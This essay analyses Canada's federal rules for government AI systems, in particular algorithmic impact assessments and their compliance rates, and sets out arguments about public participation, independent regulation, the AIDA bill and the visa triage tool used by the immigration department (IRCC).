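The 27 known AIAs equal 6.6% of the number of systems in the AI Register (409), but this percentage doesn't measure how often departments comply with the Directive.

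Many of the 409 systems do not need an AIA. Some do not support any administrative decision, and others fall outside the Directive because of their age, their stage of testing or the body that runs them. Existing systems also had until June 24, 2026 to comply with the Directive, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for helping organisations comply with Canadian AI rules, so a missing AIA before then was not necessarily a breach.

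The AI Register also misses systems that need an AIA. The Directive covers simple rule-based software, which may not count as AI. Because the Secretariat used AIAs to help compile the register, a system that a department never assessed was less likely to appear in it. Some of the 27 AIAs may be for pilots that ended or systems that departments have retired.

The published counts are therefore consistent with either a high or a low compliance rate. About 160 systems in the AI Register are in production. Suppose all 27 AIAs are for systems still in use. The compliance rate would be 90% if only 30 systems in use needed an AIA, and 18% if 150 did.

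The rate that matters is:

**compliance rate = covered systems in use with a current, published AIA ÷ all covered systems in use**

To calculate it, the government would need to record a few more facts about each system:

- whether it makes or supports an administrative decision, and which one;
- when it went into use and when it last changed significantly;
- whether the Directive exempts it, and on what ground;
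- where its AIA is, when the department published it and when it last updated it.

The government could add these to the AI Register, along with the rule-based systems the register now leaves out. The publication date would also show whether the department released the AIA before or after launch. The Secretariat could publish a count, without names, of the systems that departments withhold for security reasons.

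The signed compliance summaries proposed in the fourth review could supply some of this information for new systems. But National Defence's explanation suggests that a department can wrongly believe its system is exempt, and such a department would have no reason to send a summary. Someone outside the department would also have to check a sample of systems without AIAs to see whether they were exempt.

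## The case for public oversight

Brandusescu would still object to the federal rules if every department published an honest AIA on time, because the people a system affects have no power over it. She has not set this argument out formally, but across her work from 2021 to 2025 it has three steps:

1. Tools such as the AIA do not change how much power governments and companies have.
2. Disclosure changes little unless someone outside the department can act on it, by stopping a system or correcting a wrong.
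3. The people affected therefore need a real part in decisions about these systems.

Brandusescu addressed power in a 2021 report, writing that tools for responsible AI do not solve the systemic problems in how governments and companies are structured. The point about disclosure comes mostly from the concern about accountability and redress that Petra Molnar raised in an interview for the report. The call for participation comes mainly from Brandusescu's later work with Sieber.

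The claim about power is true but proves little, since no questionnaire could redistribute power and one can be useful without doing so. The claim about disclosure matters more, but even if it is right, it shows only that departments need to answer to an outside body, such as a regulator, a court or Parliament. Brandusescu and Sieber want both an independent regulator and public participation, and they need a separate argument for each.

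### The debate over AIDA

They made both arguments most fully about AIDA, which would have regulated companies and left out the government's own systems. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, drafted the bill. Brandusescu and Sieber (2023), in *Canada’s Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, a brief to the House of Commons industry committee, identified four problems:

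- The bill assumed that growth in AI would bring "shared prosperity", meaning gains spread across society, but did nothing to ensure it.
- ISED would both promote and regulate AI.
- The public had no part in drafting the bill.
- The bill ignored workers' rights, including those of the people abroad who screen violent material out of AI training data.

In her testimony to the committee that December, Brandusescu presented the same four problems and the brief's three recommendations: a redraft outside ISED, strong workers' rights and meaningful public participation. She also said the new version should hold national security agencies, law enforcement agencies and companies like Palantir accountable.

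The objection to ISED's two roles is that they create conflicting incentives. ISED's job includes making Canadian industry more productive and competitive, so holding back a promising AI company could work against that goal even if it was the right regulatory decision. Under the bill, the industry minister would have appointed the AI and Data Commissioner and decided which enforcement powers the commissioner received. Brandusescu and Sieber compare this with nuclear power in Japan, where the safety agency was a weaker watchdog because it had close ties to the operators and both promoted and regulated the industry.

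They say that such agencies "inevitably" favour promotion, but one disaster cannot prove that. ISED's defenders could reply that a minister answers to Parliament and that a department close to the industry can write more workable rules. But that is a reason for ISED to advise the regulator, not for the minister to control it.

The objection fits the Directive less well, because the Treasury Board Secretariat's main job is not to promote an industry. But the Secretariat is part of the government whose systems it oversees, and that government wants faster and cheaper services.

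AIDA lapsed in January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended all unfinished bills. That year, the two researchers turned their brief into a journal article and revised the recommendations to apply to any future AI law. They also now described the consultation as insufficient rather than "absent". ISED had held more than 300 invitation-only meetings after introducing the bill, but only nine with civil society.

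In September 2025, Brandusescu returned to the Directive in a sole-authored paper, *Challenging Privatization in Governance by AI* (Brandusescu, 2025). She warned that governments were moving from governing AI to letting AI govern, automating public-sector jobs and weakening democratic oversight. She asked the government to put the Directive into law and to add specific, ongoing monitoring. The 2023 recommendations in the table come from the brief with Sieber, and the 2025 ones are those in Brandusescu's paper that bear on the AIA or on government use of AI.

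| Recommendation | Year | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Redraft AIDA outside ISED, with an independent supervisory body | 2023 | Both sectors |
| Require independent audits of AI systems | 2023 | Both sectors |
| Keep a power to ban or shut down AI systems | 2023 | Both sectors |
| Make companies pay into a trust for audits and compensation | 2023 | Private sector |
| Tax AI companies more and tighten lobbying rules | 2023 | Private sector |
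| Support unions, workers' councils and class actions | 2023 | Mainly private sector |
| Protect whistleblowers | 2023 | Both sectors |
| Create a right to take part in choices to develop and use AI | 2023 | Both sectors |
| Put the Directive into law, with ongoing monitoring | 2025 | Government |
| Publish a registry of the government's free AI software trials | 2025 | Government |
| Remove Palantir from the supplier list and list companies linked to human rights abuses | 2025 | Government purchasing |
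| Make AIAs mandatory for all companies operating in Canada | 2025 | Private sector |

Of these proposals, putting the Directive into law would do the most to strengthen the existing rules for government systems. The Treasury Board could no longer weaken the duties without a vote in Parliament, and a person harmed by a system could cite a legal duty in court. The call for monitoring would change less, because departments already have to monitor outcomes and update their AIAs. A statute could still leave self-assessment unchanged, so it would not by itself give affected people a say. Extending the AIA to every company would not give them one either, and it would spread a tool that Brandusescu considers inadequate.

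### An assessment with the public in it

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, had already proposed an impact assessment with a public role in April 2018, a year before the Directive took effect. Under the plan by Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a government agency would do five things before committing to a system:

1. Publish its definition of an automated decision system, so that people can object if the definition is too narrow.
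2. Disclose its existing and proposed systems, with their purpose, reach and timetable.
3. Assess the possible harms and plan how to deal with them, including by talking to the communities affected.
4. Plan how outside researchers will examine the system once it is running.
5. Take public comments on all of the above.

If the agency concealed a system, or assessed it badly, and then refused to fix the problem, members of the public could go to an oversight body or a court. A successful challenge could keep the system out of use. The agency would also renew the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years, with new chances to comment and object. The plan covers systems that an agency gets for free, a gap that worries Brandusescu in the case of software trials. Reisman and colleagues give the example of Palantir, which donated its software to the New Orleans police and so made it less visible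 to the city council.

Canada's version includes self-assessment and publication but no comment period or special right to challenge an assessment. It has a peer reviewer whom the department chooses, instead of open access for researchers. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, a research paper on such schemes, calls the Canadian one "checklist-style". The AI Now researchers had warned that, without oversight, agencies could treat an assessment as a box to tick and forget.

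The AIA includes questions about consultation inside and outside government, but they have little effect on the score and record whom the department chose to consult. A comment period is also open to people the department overlooked or would prefer not to hear from.

AI Now's plan has limits too. The agency would still write its own assessment and run the comment period. Reisman and colleagues modelled the plan partly on American environmental impact statements, which they say have made agencies more sensitive to the environment but have not solved environmental degradation.

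A case in San José, California, shows what can happen when residents take part but cannot block a system. The city was testing cameras on a municipal vehicle, with software trained to detect potholes and illegal dumping, as well as tents and vehicles that people might be living in. The city's privacy office worked with Data & Society, an American research institute, to hear from residents before any wider rollout. Young and Kneese (2025) report in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that many residents feared the city would use the system to punish homeless people instead of helping them find housing.

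While the assessment was under way, the Guardian ran a front-page story about the pilot. The city then dropped tents and lived-in vehicles from its goals and focused on road safety. Young and Kneese, whose institute ran the assessment, concluded that the article influenced the city more than the assessment did, and that such assessments rarely include anything that compels an organisation to act.

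This supports Molnar's worry about redress, but it also counts against the claim that disclosure alone changes little, since publicity changed the city's plans without any new legal power. The assessment may also have contributed, because residents named road safety as a priority during it. One case is not enough to separate the two effects. It suggests that a city will respond to a front-page scandal, but that does little for people affected by the many systems that newspapers don't cover.

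### What visa applicants could understand

A June 2026 study of IRCC's triage tool for overseas visitor visas is the best Canadian evidence on whether disclosure reaches the people affected. The tool sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. Officers still screen those applicants for admissibility, and only officers can refuse anyone.

Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared official documents about the tool with what applicants wrote online. The documents were IRCC's AIA and a peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research agency. The applicants' accounts came from 3,227 posts in five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers closely read the three specifically about these visas, which held roughly 160 posts, or about 5% of the total.

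As documented, the tool appears well governed. IRCC reported bias testing, audit trails and a log of cases where staff overrode the system, although it had not published many of the supporting documents. The peer reviewers called the general approach "excellent, simple and clear" and suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept its decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests, because it was easier to explain. IRCC rated the tool's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as little or none.

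Applicants saw the process very differently. One person asked why an officer had refused a friend a transit visa for lack of money when the friend had C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. Others wondered whether holding a US visa would speed up the process, or compared waiting times to guess when they would hear back. A pregnant applicant whose parents had been refused visas did not know whether applying again before the birth would hurt their chances later.

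Das and colleagues concluded that the tool was explainable to the officials and experts who check it but not to applicants. They also argued that people's nationality and location affect how exposed they are to delay and scrutiny, and that the AIA underrates the harm of waiting. The questionnaire's format is part of the problem, since only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer.

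The study is good evidence that a published AIA can leave applicants uninformed, but much weaker evidence that the triage tool harmed them. Officers made all the refusals, so those described on Reddit may have had nothing to do with the software, and the researchers did not compare applicants who went through triage with those who did not. Vague refusal letters would be frustrating even if no computer were involved. The researchers also do not treat Reddit users as representative, and they could not recover deleted posts.

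The study also did not test whether public participation would have helped. IRCC's AIA mentions consultations with academics, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner and immigration lawyers, among others. Applicants might have told IRCC more about how waiting affects them. But many applicants live abroad and cannot vote in Canada, so a citizens' assembly drawn from the Canadian public would leave out most of the people this tool sorts. Brandusescu and Sieber recognise this difficulty when they ask whether "the public" includes refugees, and they want both affected people and the general public to take part. They do not explain how to weigh the two groups' views when the groups disagree.

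### Courts, delay and expertise

Government decisions already face outside checks. People refused by a federal department can generally ask the Federal Court to review the decision once they have used up any appeals. The court can set aside an unreasonable or unfair decision and send it back for a new one, or order a department to decide a case that has waited too long. Judges are independent and hear both sides, and unlike most citizens' panels, they can bind the government. The Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner can also investigate departments. A new overseer might duplicate this work and leave people less sure where to complain.

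Courts mostly review one decision at a time, after it has been made. An applicant whom the triage tool sends to a slower queue has no refusal to challenge and may not know that software was involved. Officers do not know the triage rules, so the reasons they give for a refusal will not explain how the tool sorted the application. Court review is a good remedy for a wrong refusal, but it is unlikely to reveal that a system delays applicants from a particular country.

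Participation has practical problems. If a department had to hold an assembly for every new tool, people would wait longer for improvements that might help them. Companies and organised groups can also attend more meetings than a newcomer with two jobs, so an open process can give more influence to those who already have it.

Brandusescu and Sieber accept part of this. They say that money often shapes the agendas of forums that bring together companies, officials and civil society, and propose paying members of citizens' assemblies. They also concede that broad participation slows things down, but argue that it produces better solutions and reveals harms earlier. Young and Kneese go further and see the delay itself as valuable because it gives officials time to reflect. Brandusescu was less candid in her testimony than in the brief, since she told the committee that participation would drive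 innovation, "not slow it down."

The brief's position is more convincing. Payment makes it easier to attend, but whoever sets the agenda and picks the expert witnesses still has a lot of influence. A department could limit the delay by reserving full public participation for high-impact systems, but then someone else would need to check how the department rates its systems.

The public may also miss errors that experts would catch. Refusals were a small minority of cases in the visa tool's training data, and a model trained on such data can look accurate overall while doing badly on refusals. The National Research Council's reviewers examined how IRCC had dealt with this problem, which a panel of applicants would probably not have thought to ask about.

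Brandusescu and Sieber reply that participants do not need technical knowledge because they bring their own experience. This is a good argument for involving them in decisions about what a model should be used for, but a weak one for having them judge whether it works. The visa reviewers mainly judged the modelling rather than how officers made decisions, while the residents of San José focused immediately on what the city would do with the images. Experts can show how accurately a tool sorts people, but their expertise cannot settle who ought to wait longer. That is a reason to have both kinds of review.

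### The 2026 national strategy

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the Government of Canada published in June 2026, mentions neither the Directive nor the AIA. It creates no independent overseer for government systems and gives the public no new right to comment on a system or challenge it.

Some of the strategy's measures could still affect how departments use AI. The government promises to keep a "human-in-the-loop" for meaningful decisions, which the Directive already requires for final decisions at levels III and IV. It will recruit technical staff who can evaluate AI systems, which could help with Brandusescu's worry that departments do not understand what they buy. It will also continue reviewing the Privacy Act, which governs its own use of personal information, and will consider transparency in that review. The review could eventually give people stronger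 rights, but the strategy does not commit to any particular change.

Other measures that sound like oversight mostly serve other purposes. The Canadian AI Safety Institute will get $50 million to expand its work, including evaluations of AI models, but a safe model can still be part of an unfair benefits system. A new certification programme will help people identify trustworthy products on the market. Unpublished's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* objects that the government will have no legal duty to disclose the audits and decisions in its safety investigations, whereas AIDA, though flawed, included some requirements for public disclosure.

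The government consulted more openly on the strategy than it had on AIDA, receiving more than 11,000 submissions and taking advice from a 28-member task force. This partly addresses the complaint about closed drafting, but consultation on national policy does not give the public a say in whether a department should use a particular tool.

The strategy also makes the objection about ISED's two roles more relevant to government systems. The Government of Canada plans to speed up its own AI purchases and to act as an "anchor customer" that helps Canadian AI companies grow. A department that turned down a risky Canadian product would work against that goal, and the Treasury Board Secretariat would enforce the Directive on behalf of a government that wants the sale to go through.
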